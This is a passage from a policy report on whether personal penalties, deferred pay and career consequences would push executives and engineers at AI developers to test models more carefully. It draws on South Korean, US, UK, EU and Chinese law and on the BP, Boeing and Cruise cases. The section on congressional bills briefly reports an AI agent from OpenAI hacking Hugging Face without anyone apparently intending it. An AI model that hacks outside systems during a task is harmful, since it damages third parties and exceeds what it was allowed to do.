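| 50 or more workers, covered from 2022 | 248 | 244 | −2% |
| Fewer than 50 workers, mostly covered from 2024 | 435 | 354 | −19% |

Deaths fell faster in the smaller workplaces than in the larger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the threat of prison had saved many lives. This comparison of changes in two groups, called difference-in-differences, is more informative than the fall in total deaths nationally from 683 to 598, which might suggest that the Act worked.

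The comparison has serious weaknesses. A construction slump could have reduced deaths at small building sites, and some small firms may have improved safety early because they knew the Act was coming. One large fire or collapse can noticeably change a year's count, and the two groups differ in many ways. The figures therefore do not prove that the Act failed, but they also do not support the view that it greatly reduced deaths in its first two years.

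The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, also found no statistically clear fall in deaths when it reviewed the Act in 2025. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Of 1,252 cases since the Act took effect, 73% were still under investigation, and courts had suspended the prison sentence in about 86% of convictions. The first convictions came in April 2023, so chief executives had seen no convictions under the Act for most of the period in the table.

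At least one trial court has since been harsher. In September 2025, it sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years in prison over a factory fire that killed 23 people. If chief executives respond to what courts do, sentences like this could have more effect than enforcement did in the Act's early years.

### Convicting executives without proof of knowledge

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors in the United States can convict some executives without showing that they knew about a violation. The doctrine applies mainly to laws on food, drugs and pollution. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses and wrote to Park, who asked his staff to deal with the problem. Inspectors found rats again a few months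 later.

Park was fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An executive can escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation, but delegating the task is not enough.

Modern penalties can be heavier. A first offense under the food and drug law carries up to a year in prison. In 2010, eggs from Quality Egg caused a nationwide salmonella outbreak. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, who managed it, pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, though the judges who did so relied partly on evidence that the men had been careless.

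In 2007 three executives of the drug company Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty under the same doctrine after the company misled doctors about how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. They paid a combined $34.5 million. The government then barred them from working with federal health programs for years, which nearly ends a drug executive's career.

Prosecutors use the doctrine too rarely for anyone to have measured its effect on safety well, but one executive from a related industry thinks personal liability changed how he worked. In the opinion piece *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that when he ran Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, he pushed his teams to look for risks and made sure that problems reached him early. He argues that a checklist covers what managers should test, but "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't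 on the list." If he is right, personal liability might improve the parts of safety effort that outsiders can't see. However, he is recalling his own good conduct, and the piece offers no comparison with founders who faced less liability. He also invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is at least arguing for rules that would apply to companies he has invested in.

The doctrine would apply to an AI developer only if its product fell under one of these laws, for example as a medical device. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent probably does not fall under any of them.

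### Deferred pay and clawback

If a company defers part of a bonus for several years, it can cancel that part if the decision behind the bonus turns out badly. Bankers call this malus. Recovering a bonus that has already been paid is called clawback, and it is harder to enforce because the executive may have spent the money or may fight in court to keep it.

British rules require banks to defer at least 40% of large bonuses. Senior managers used to wait at least seven years to receive the full amount, but the Prudential Regulation Authority cut the minimum to four years in October 2025, partly to make London more competitive. Banks must also be able to claw back bonuses for misconduct or a serious failure of risk management, even if their accounts were correct.

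Harris and colleagues tested malus in a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England in 2018, paying participants bonuses based on the results of their investment choices. Participants took less risk when they could lose a bonus over a bad outcome, but this effect weakened when they had to reach a performance target to earn the bonus. Malus might likewise do less to reduce risk-taking at an AI company that deferred bonuses but paid them only for beating a rival to launch. The stakes in the experiment were small, so it gives only a rough idea of how people would act with millions of dollars at stake.

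The main American rule is much narrower. Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to take back some of their executives' pay after an accounting restatement, which is a correction to published accounts. The company must recover any pay from the previous three years that an executive would not have received under the corrected figures. It must do this even if the executive was not at fault, and it may not compensate them for the loss.

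Suppose an executive receives a $3 million bonus because revenue reached $20 billion. If the company later corrects that figure to $18 billion, which would have earned a bonus of only $1 million, it must recover $2 million. Now suppose that revenue really was $20 billion, because the executive cut testing short to launch a model early. A year later the model causes an accident that costs the company $10 billion. The company records that loss in the year of the accident. The earlier accounts were correct, so the company does not restate them and the executive keeps the $3 million.

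The rule also covers only executive officers, and only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. Stock that vests only because someone has stayed at the company is exempt. Even a restatement would therefore not affect most of what a research lead or an engineer at Anthropic earns. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so the rule does not apply to it.

Companies can choose to go further. Wells Fargo's board took back executives' pay over a sales scandal even though the bank had not restated its financial results. An AI developer's board could likewise set terms that let it take back stock from anyone who hides a failed safety test or launches a model without a required approval.

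### Who existing AI laws can punish

The main AI safety laws in America and Europe punish companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. One criterion for being a large developer is annual revenue above $500 million, so in practice the penalty falls on a company. A co-founder who owned 1.3% of Anthropic would bear about $13,000 of a $1 million penalty through their shares.

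New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is large enough for shareholders to notice, but the Act sets no fine for the executive who made the decision that led to the violation.

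China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer violations to older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, which allow fines on both the company and the staff directly responsible. Under the privacy law, regulators can fine a responsible person up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for a serious violation and bar them from senior jobs for a time. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data. They also fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each, which together came to about 0.025% of the company's fine.

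| Law | Whom it can penalize | Highest fine on a company | Highest fine on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | $1 million per violation | None for executives |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | $3 million for a repeat violation | None for executives |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | 3% of revenue or €15 million | None for executives |
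| China's privacy law | Companies and responsible staff | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue | 1 million yuan |

In late September 2026, leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. Tsetis notes that the accord is voluntary and holds nobody personally accountable.

### Two bills that mention prison

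Two bills in the American Congress from autumn 2026 could send people to prison. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose to make AI companies answer for hacking by their agents. They want to close a gap exposed by the July attack on Hugging Face. American hacking law mostly punishes people who intend to break into a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not make clear who is liable.

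*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable for running an agent that they knew would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

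That is a low standard for a crime, since the developer could be guilty through carelessness. It is less clear whether executives could go to prison under the bill, as Murphy says. In 葉's account, the offenses apply to "operators" and "developers", with no separate offense for a developer's managers. The hacking law already treats both individuals and companies as persons. If the developer is the company, though, prosecutors would probably have to show that a particular executive took part in the offense, much as plaintiffs do in civil suits. A clause modeled on the responsible corporate officer doctrine would make it easier to convict executives.

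Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators expect liability to give companies a stronger incentive to prevent such attacks. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so the bill may struggle to pass.

The other bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, explicitly covers individuals. It would ban superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks or could disempower humanity. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had set rules. Developers have already trained many models above that level.

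*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, says that anyone who tried to violate or get around the plan's prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. They compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the corporate death penalty, which usually means forced dissolution.

The word "persons" in that summary could include an engineer as well as a chief executive. But because the bill would punish people for doing forbidden work, it would give them a strong reason not to train a banned model and much less reason to test a permitted one thoroughly. The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

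Other bills in the same Congress would penalize companies rather than individuals. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for defying an order to shut a model down, The Next Web reports. Hawley's GUARD Act uses criminal law to address chatbots that sexually exploit children or encourage them to hurt themselves, but Office of Sen. Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) describes the penalties as falling on companies, which cannot be imprisoned.

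### How large a personal penalty must be

Polinsky and Shavell argued for personal penalties on the ground that the state can threaten employees with more than an employer can. In the invented firm described earlier, the research lead gains $60,000 from skipping thorough tests and expects to lose $48,000, so a penalty would have to add at least $12,000 to the expected loss to change the lead's choice. Skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so if a regulator fined the lead after every such accident, the fine would have to be at least $300,000. A fine of $100,000, roughly what Abarca paid, would add only $4,000 to the expected loss, and the lead would still skip the tests.

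The regulator could fine people for skipping a required test even if no accident followed. If it caught one case in four, a $100,000 fine would add $25,000 to the expected loss, which is more than enough. A regulator that inspects often can therefore use much smaller penalties than one that waits for a disaster. But inspectors, like courts, may struggle to tell whether the researchers did the test well.

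Fines of this size would have almost no effect on a co-founder with $22.8 billion of stock, since $1 million is about 0.004% of that stake. A prison sentence would still affect them, because they could not use their money to recover the lost time or pass the sentence on to an insurer. This is probably the best reason to consider criminal penalties for the founders of AI companies in particular. The argument depends on courts being willing to impose prison sentences, and the Korean experience suggests that they often are not in cases of ordinary carelessness.

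### Objections to punishing individuals

A company might arrange for someone with little power to take the blame. After South Korea passed its Act, many large companies appointed chief safety officers, partly in the hope that prosecutors would charge them instead of the chief executive. In the TSB case, regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive, who had resigned in 2018. Britain makes it harder to pick a scapegoat by requiring banks to name the responsible person before anything goes wrong and letting regulators veto the choice. But a bank can still make a manager responsible for a system without giving them enough authority to delay its launch.

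Managers may also respond by producing paperwork that protects them. A British manager has to show that they took reasonable steps, which is easier with a thick file of minutes and sign-offs. Some of this paperwork is useful. If an AI developer had to record who approved a launch and what the test results were, executives would find it harder to ignore a bad result, and investigators could more easily learn what happened. But managers may keep uncomfortable findings out of the file. The responsible corporate officer doctrine partly avoids this problem because it doesn't accept ignorance as a defense.

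Personal liability could drive talented people to other countries or industries. Companies could pay more to keep them, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example, but pay may not be enough if the risk is prison. Safety could get worse if the most cautious researchers leave and the overconfident ones stay. But Cappelletti reports that a number of AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill despite its 20-year sentences. They are a small and unusual group, but their support suggests that some safety-minded staff would accept tough penalties to slow everyone down.

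Companies may also pay the penalties for their staff, as they usually do with damages. Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to pay or insure against the regulators' fines on individuals. A company can still pay its managers more in advance to make up for the risk. The managers would nonetheless have a reason to be careful, because they keep the higher salary either way but lose the amount of the fine if they are careless. A large bonus soon after a fine would remove that reason, and a regulator might find it hard to prove that the bonus was meant to cover the fine.

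## What misconduct does to careers and reputations

A company can reimburse an executive for damages more easily than it can restore their career. Someone who loses a job after an accident may struggle to find another as good, even if no court blames them. In the invented firm described earlier, career loss made up $8,000 of the $10,000 that the engineer expected to lose by skipping tests, but those figures were guesses. Economists have measured real career losses among managers, brokers and bankers, and their results differ widely.

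A career penalty is what a person loses in working life because of a link to wrongdoing, including their post, pay in later jobs and seats on company boards. A company's reputational loss is the profit it gives up because customers, lenders or recruits trust it less. An executive bears that loss mainly through their shares in the company. One loss can rise as the other falls, since a company may fire a manager to win back trust.

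### Managers whom regulators blame

*The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) reports some of the harshest penalties. It follows all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible for misstated accounts in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28%, and the jail sentences averaged 4.3 years. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more.

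Some of the 93% would have left anyway, because enforcement can take years. If one manager in ten leaves in an ordinary year, about 41% will have left after five years even without a scandal.

Nine years earlier, Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999) had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud*. In a simple comparison, they found somewhat higher turnover among senior managers and directors at companies suspected of fraud or charged with it, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for other features of the companies.

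Karpoff worked on both studies, and their differing results can be reconciled because the earlier one covered everyone at the top of the company, while the later one covered only the people whom regulators blamed. If a company has ten senior managers and fires the one responsible, that person's career suffers badly, but turnover in the whole group rises by only ten percentage points, which could be hard to tell apart from ordinary departures.

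In *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting*, Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2005) found that 60% of companies that corrected their published accounts in 1997 or 1998 lost at least one top manager within two years, compared with 35% of similar companies.

An executive who loses a job over misconduct may still gain overall if the misconduct paid well enough. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) adds up what top executives gained and lost in serious cases from 2003 to 2015. The gains included bonuses and profits on shares while the misconduct lasted, and the costs included fines, losses on shares and lost earnings once it came out.

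| Source of the case | Average gain | Average cost | Executives who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | $5.3 million | $20 million | 2.7% |
| Lawsuits by investors | $13.4 million | $38.5 million | 24.1% |
| Corrections to published accounts | $6.9 million | $13.5 million | 32.1% |

Companies fired only 39% of these executives when the misconduct came out, and 64% of those they fired found another job, usually at a small private company. The executives who gained overall had mostly kept their jobs and held less stock. For those who lost overall, the career loss could be much smaller than the loss on shares. One chief financial officer lost about $7.1 million on shares and about $400,000 in future earnings.

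Amiram and colleagues warn that these estimates involve a lot of judgment. They left out social disgrace and, in the enforcement cases, executives under criminal investigation, so the true costs are probably higher. But the table supports the idea that being named by a regulator matters a great deal.

Closeness to the decision seems to matter too. *Labor market consequences of accounting fraud* tracked the board members of accused companies for three years. Directors who were also executives were more than twice as likely as other directors to lose their seat on the accused company's board, and at least five times as likely to lose a seat on another company's board.

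### Brokers who broke the rules and bankers who followed orders

An engineer or a research lead has more in common with a financial adviser than with a chief executive. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used the public records of about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015, which show, for example, when a customer has won a dispute against an adviser. To isolate the effect of misconduct, they compared advisers at the same company, in the same county and at the same time.

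Nearly half of advisers lost or left their jobs within a year of misconduct, compared with 19% of advisers without recent misconduct. Advisers whose misconduct cost more were more likely to go. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. NBER's *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* reports that about three-quarters of advisers who committed misconduct were still working in the industry a year later.

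Egan and colleagues found that the advisers tended to move to companies that paid less, already employed more people with misconduct records, and were less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. An adviser who expects to break the rules again may find such an employer attractive.

*Do labor markets discipline?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) compared senior bankers who packaged risky home loans into securities before the 2008 financial crisis with similar colleagues elsewhere in the same banks. The mortgage bankers were about as likely as those colleagues to keep their jobs, win promotion and move to other employers. Even those who had signed deals that later led to lawsuits did no worse.

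VICE's *The Bankers Behind the Financial Crisis Actually Got Promoted* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which followed 715 people. By 2016, 85% of them still worked in finance and 63% had moved to a better job title. The banks had paid more than $300 billion in penalties by then, but the people who had done the work suffered almost no damage to their careers.

Griffin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that top managers had implicitly approved of the business. A bank can fire a broker who cheats a customer and call it one person's fault. If it fires hundreds of people for doing what their bosses wanted, it draws attention to the bosses. The same could happen at an AI developer. If leaders set a launch date that left no time for thorough tests, they would find it awkward to fire the engineers who skipped them. An engineer who secretly faked a test result, however,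 would probably be fired within days.

### How much of the loss comes from losing any job

Employers in finance may be unusually forgiving of misconduct. *External Labor Market Punishment in Finance* (Hamdi, Kalda and Pal, 2023) uses payroll records from more than 5,000 employers. In finance, people fired for misconduct later earned 2.8% to 8.6% more than similar people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Outside finance, people fired for misconduct earned 4.4% to 8.1% less.

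Both groups earned less than people who kept their jobs. Across all industries, a layoff cut earnings by 28%, and earnings were still 23% lower four years later. Outside finance, then, most of the damage seems to come from losing a job, and losing it for misconduct adds only a little.

Hamdi and colleagues suggest that finance is different because its products pay off later, which makes it hard to tell bad luck from misconduct. AI research has some of the same problem. If a model causes harm a year after release, a new employer may not know whether a particular engineer was careless. But the forgiving pattern appeared only in finance, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI shares it.

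### A scandal on the résumé

Executives can earn less because of misconduct they had nothing to do with. In *Does corporate misconduct affect the future compensation of alumni managers?*, Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2020) used a search firm's data on 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Those who had once worked for a company, but left before it committed financial misconduct, got lower pay when they changed jobs. The effect was stronger for people who had held senior posts and for recent scandals. InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* puts the loss at about 10% for financial executives.

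Recruiters told Groysberg and colleagues why a company can hire such an executive for less pay. The company can run a background check and learn that the executive is innocent, but other employers don't see the result, so the executive has fewer rival offers.

A scandal may damage employees' careers only if it sets their employer apart from its rivals. That would explain why innocent people lost pay while mortgage bankers lost nothing. Nearly every large bank had sold mortgage securities, so banks had little reason to look down on a rival's staff for doing the same. An accident at a single AI developer might therefore harm its staff's careers for years, but a bad practice that every developer shared probably would not.

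This kind of penalty has one advantage over shares as an incentive, which is that it's harder to escape. An engineer can sell stock before an accident and keep the money, but can't so easily hide having worked for the company.

### When the victims are strangers

Most of this research is about people who misled investors or clients. Many AI accidents would instead hurt outsiders, such as the owners of machines that an AI agent hacks. The closest evidence comes from research on pollution.

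Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, asked whether investors punish polluters beyond the legal penalties. For example, if news of a violation lowers a company's value by $50 million and the company will pay $20 million in fines and cleanup costs, the other $30 million is a sign of lost reputation. According to Mirova's summary, they studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and knew the fine for 148.

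Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, again found no significant reputational loss, on average, in more recent data.

Accounting fraud damages a company's reputation much more than pollution does. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that the reputational loss from fraud was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. Investors who learn that a company lied about its profits have to wonder what else it lied about, whereas someone who buys a frying pan is no worse off because the factory polluted a river. The calculation in which DuPont's 1984 decision looked close for shareholders left out reputation, but these results suggest that the omission may not have mattered much.

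Boards have less reason to fire a manager over harm that costs shareholders little. Career penalties for harming strangers may therefore depend on liability, because lawsuits and fines make that harm costly to the company. If courts rarely made AI developers pay, it would be unwise to rely on career penalties to motivate safety effort instead.

AI doesn't fit the pollution pattern perfectly. The teenagers in the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI used the companies' products, so other users and their parents have reason to worry. A bank that reads about an AI agent breaking into another company may also wonder what the agent would do inside the bank.

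Employees may care about strangers more than investors do. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes research on 735 large American companies from 2013 to 2020. Staff became more likely to leave after regulators penalized their employer for harming people other than shareholders. Such departures could hurt an AI developer badly, since much of its value lies in a small number of researchers. But the study is about employees who choose to leave, not whether the responsible executives lost their jobs. Boards do sometimes remove a chief executive after fatal accidents, as Boeing's did in 2019.

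### What happened to Cruise's leaders

Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors controlled, is a rare example from AI. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco. One of Cruise's driverless cars then hit her too and dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise was criticized for not fully disclosing the dragging to California officials, according to Axios' *GM's Cruise fires key leaders amid robotaxi investigations* (2023). California halted Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco, and the company took all its cars in the United States off the road for a safety review.

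The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned within weeks. In December Cruise dismissed nine more leaders, including the chief operating officer, Gil West (Lynch, 2023, *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens*). The company also laid off 900 workers, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with the crash or what officials heard about it. This all happened in less than three months, much faster than most lawsuits.

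The lesson other executives would draw is less clear. Axios names three of the nine. Besides West, they were the head of government affairs and the chief legal counsel, whose jobs were to deal with officials and the law, not to make the cars safer. A cautious executive might conclude that hiding an accident is dangerous, which is useful, but not necessarily that testing too little is dangerous.

The case also seems to contradict the pollution studies, because Cruise lost far more than it paid in legal penalties. It later admitted to filing a false report about the crash and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors, which had once hoped for $1 billion in annual revenue from Cruise by 2025, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, and losing it shut the business down. An AI developer generally needs no permit to release a chatbot,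 so a similar accident might do the developer less damage.

Vogt recovered quickly. About five months after he resigned, he announced a household robotics startup, The Bot Company, which had already raised $150 million (Verdict). By March 2025 investors valued it at $2 billion, although it had no revenue and had not released a product (Reuters, *Former Cruise CEO Vogt's robotics startup valued at $2 billion*, 2025). That October it was about to raise more money at a valuation of over $4 billion (Bloomberg, *Cruise Founder's Robot Startup Is in Talks for $4 Billion Value*, 2025). West became chief executive of the car rental company Hertz in April 2024.

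Vogt lost control of a company he had spent ten years building, and that may have hurt more than any loss of money. But even a 10% stake in the new company would have been worth $200 million in March 2025. The founder in the invented firm faced a career loss of $2 million after an accident, and that figure may be too high for someone like Vogt. He and West are only two people, though, and both were well known before the crash. A middle manager who had worked for the same employer may have had a harder time.

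### Scarce talent

Being fired is a weak threat to someone with other job offers. Kecht and Schneider (2026) tested this in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, which studies American bankers who arrange large corporate loans. A bank learns only later whether a loan was bad, much as an AI developer may learn only later that its tests were poor.

For each bank, researchers measured hiring at other institutions where its bankers had former coworkers. When those job prospects improved, bankers lent more to risky borrowers without charging higher interest to compensate for the risk. Bankers whose borrowers got into trouble were normally more likely to leave their jobs afterwards. A moderately large improvement in job prospects (one standard deviation) offset 80% to 86% of that effect.

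One reason is that a banker with good job prospects may leave before the loan goes bad, and has less to fear from being fired anyway. Kecht and Schneider also argue that banks become less willing to fire people when rivals are hiring, because the threat of being fired then does less to make bankers careful.

The causal claim holds only if hiring elsewhere did not coincide with some other reason to take risks. The researchers checked this in several ways, such as by controlling for how much the connected banks were lending, and the result held. The effect was weaker in states that had made it easier to enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving for a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce such agreements.

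Leading AI researchers probably have even better prospects than these bankers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft announced within three days that it would hire him.

In the invented firm, the research lead expected to lose $48,000 by skipping the tests and to gain $60,000. The loss figure assumed a career loss of $500,000 after an accident. If the lead could find a comparable job quickly, so that the career loss was only $100,000, the expected loss would fall to $32,000. A regulator who wanted to change the lead's mind would then have to add $28,000 to the expected loss instead of $12,000.

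The penalty could shrink further if employers admire people who ship powerful models fast. A researcher who launched a model early might be more attractive to a rival that wants to move quickly, even if the model later caused harm. The studies of financial advisers suggest that careless advisers end up at firms that are also careless, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

A very bad accident might be different. If it led governments to restrict AI development, every developer might stop hiring at once, and a researcher who needed another job might have no offers.

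### What colleagues can see

Close colleagues often know whether a team tested a model carefully, which outsiders struggle to judge. If those colleagues respect careful work, someone who skips a test loses standing with them immediately, whether or not an accident happens.

Colleagues' disapproval can be a strong deterrent because it doesn't depend on an accident happening. The engineer in the invented example expected to lose $10,000 by skipping the tests and to gain $17,000, including $15,000 from a bonus or better standing at work. If colleagues were certain to find out, and the engineer would pay $8,000 to avoid their disapproval, the gain would fall to $9,000 and the engineer would run the tests. If the same $8,000 loss came only after an accident, skipping the tests would add just $320 to the expected loss, because it raises the risk of an accident by four percentage points.

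Some AI researchers seem to care about safety enough for this to work. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. In his case, demand for scarce talent protected someone who spoke up for safety, the reverse of what happened with the bankers.

Leike chose to work on safety, so he may not be typical of engineers on a product team with a deadline. If the researchers who care most about safety leave an employer they distrust, the colleagues who stay may also be less bothered by a skipped test than those at other companies.

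## Large corporate penalties and the decisions that followed

If a company's losses reach the people who run it, those people should make safer choices after the company pays a large penalty. At BP, Boeing and Wells Fargo, that happened late, partly or not at all. Siemens is the usual example of a company that reformed. Official investigators have read internal documents from all four companies, which makes it unusually easy to see who made the harmful choices and what those people lost.

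### BP after the Texas City explosion

In March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. The liquid shot out of a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces the causes to 1999, when BP's chief executive, John Browne, told the company's business units to cut costs by at least 25%. The head of one refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make all of it. Managers at Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting maintenance, inspection staff, training and fire drills.

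BP's executives had plenty of warning. They saw a 2002 study that found more than 80 leaks at the refinery in two years and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Two months after the study, the head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed a death at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. By then, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), executives had challenged their refineries to cut another 25% from their budgets.

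The bonus plan rewarded these cuts. At Texas City, half of the bonus depended on cost control and a tenth on safety, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was an injury rate that did not count deaths. A manager could therefore make an explosion more likely and still earn the safety part of the bonus, as long as few workers were hurt in everyday accidents. An internal BP review in 2002 had linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending, which makes it hard to accept what BP told PBS NewsHour, that its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor.

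Ten people died at the refinery in the 20 years before the explosion, and the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, collected $77,860 in fines over that period. After the explosion, OSHA fined BP more than $21 million, the agency's largest penalty until then. BP earned about that much every eight or nine hours in 2005. BP also paid a $50 million criminal fine and set aside about $2 billion for victims, which was a more serious cost.

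BP fired six refinery workers. In 2007 an internal report concluded that the company should also dismiss four managers, the most senior of them a vice president for refining and marketing. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the internal report put John Manzoni, who ran the whole refining and marketing business, in a lower tier of blame. The internal report found that he had given process safety less priority than commercial issues but did not call for his dismissal. Browne resigned that May for an unrelated reason, after giving a court a false statement about his private life. Leaving early reportedly cost him up to £15.5 million.

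BP promised to remove the kind of vent that had caused the explosion, and it moved workers' trailers away from dangerous equipment. But in 2009 OSHA found that BP had still not fixed many of the refinery's hazards and proposed another $87 million in fines. BP later paid about $51 million of that for failing to make the repairs.

In April 2010 gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The well was weeks behind schedule and about $58 million over budget. A presidential commission listed decisions that had saved time but made a blowout more likely. For example, BP's team sent home contractors who had come to test the cement that sealed the well. The test might not have revealed the fault, but skipping it closely resembles a research lead skipping an evaluation to keep a launch date.

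The Texas City penalties seem to have had little effect on BP as a whole, but they could have made its refineries safer. Refining and drilling were separate businesses with different managers, so the Deepwater Horizon disaster doesn't prove that the penalties had no effect.

Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $65 billion, hundreds of times more than all its fines for Texas City. Tony Hayward, who had replaced Browne, lost his job and left with a year's salary of about £1 million and a pension worth roughly £11 million. Prosecutors charged two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. One pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offense and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other.

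### Boeing's reforms and the missing bolts

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down, and the pilots knew too little about it. Congressional investigators found that Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. An employee who drew the regulators' attention to MCAS would have put the goal of avoiding simulator training at risk.

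In January 2021 Boeing admitted to conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had assessed the 737 Max. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps certain promises for a set period. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021): a criminal fine of $243.6 million, $500 million for crash victims' families, and $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the plane. Boeing had already set aside the airlines' money, so the agreement cost it about $744 million more than it had expected.

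Prosecutors blamed the deception on two employees (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, Fifth Circuit, 2026). They charged only one, a pilot who dealt with the FAA about training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits, equal to a quarter of Boeing's criminal fine. He later paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors. His successor, David Calhoun, had been on the company's board since 2009.

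Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case ended with a promise of reforms and a $237.5 million payment from insurers to Boeing. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the board then set up a safety committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

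In January 2024, two days before the agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. Boeing had laid off many employees during the pandemic and then struggled to hire experienced replacements.

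The penalties and the shareholder suit changed what Boeing's directors talked about, but not enough changed in the factory. Zurn notes that much of what the board heard about safety was unrelated to the causes of the blowout. An AI developer's board could likewise receive regular safety reports while the team running the evaluations was short of time and experienced staff.

The criminal case ended with no trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the sequence:

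- In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to put a proper program against fraud in place.
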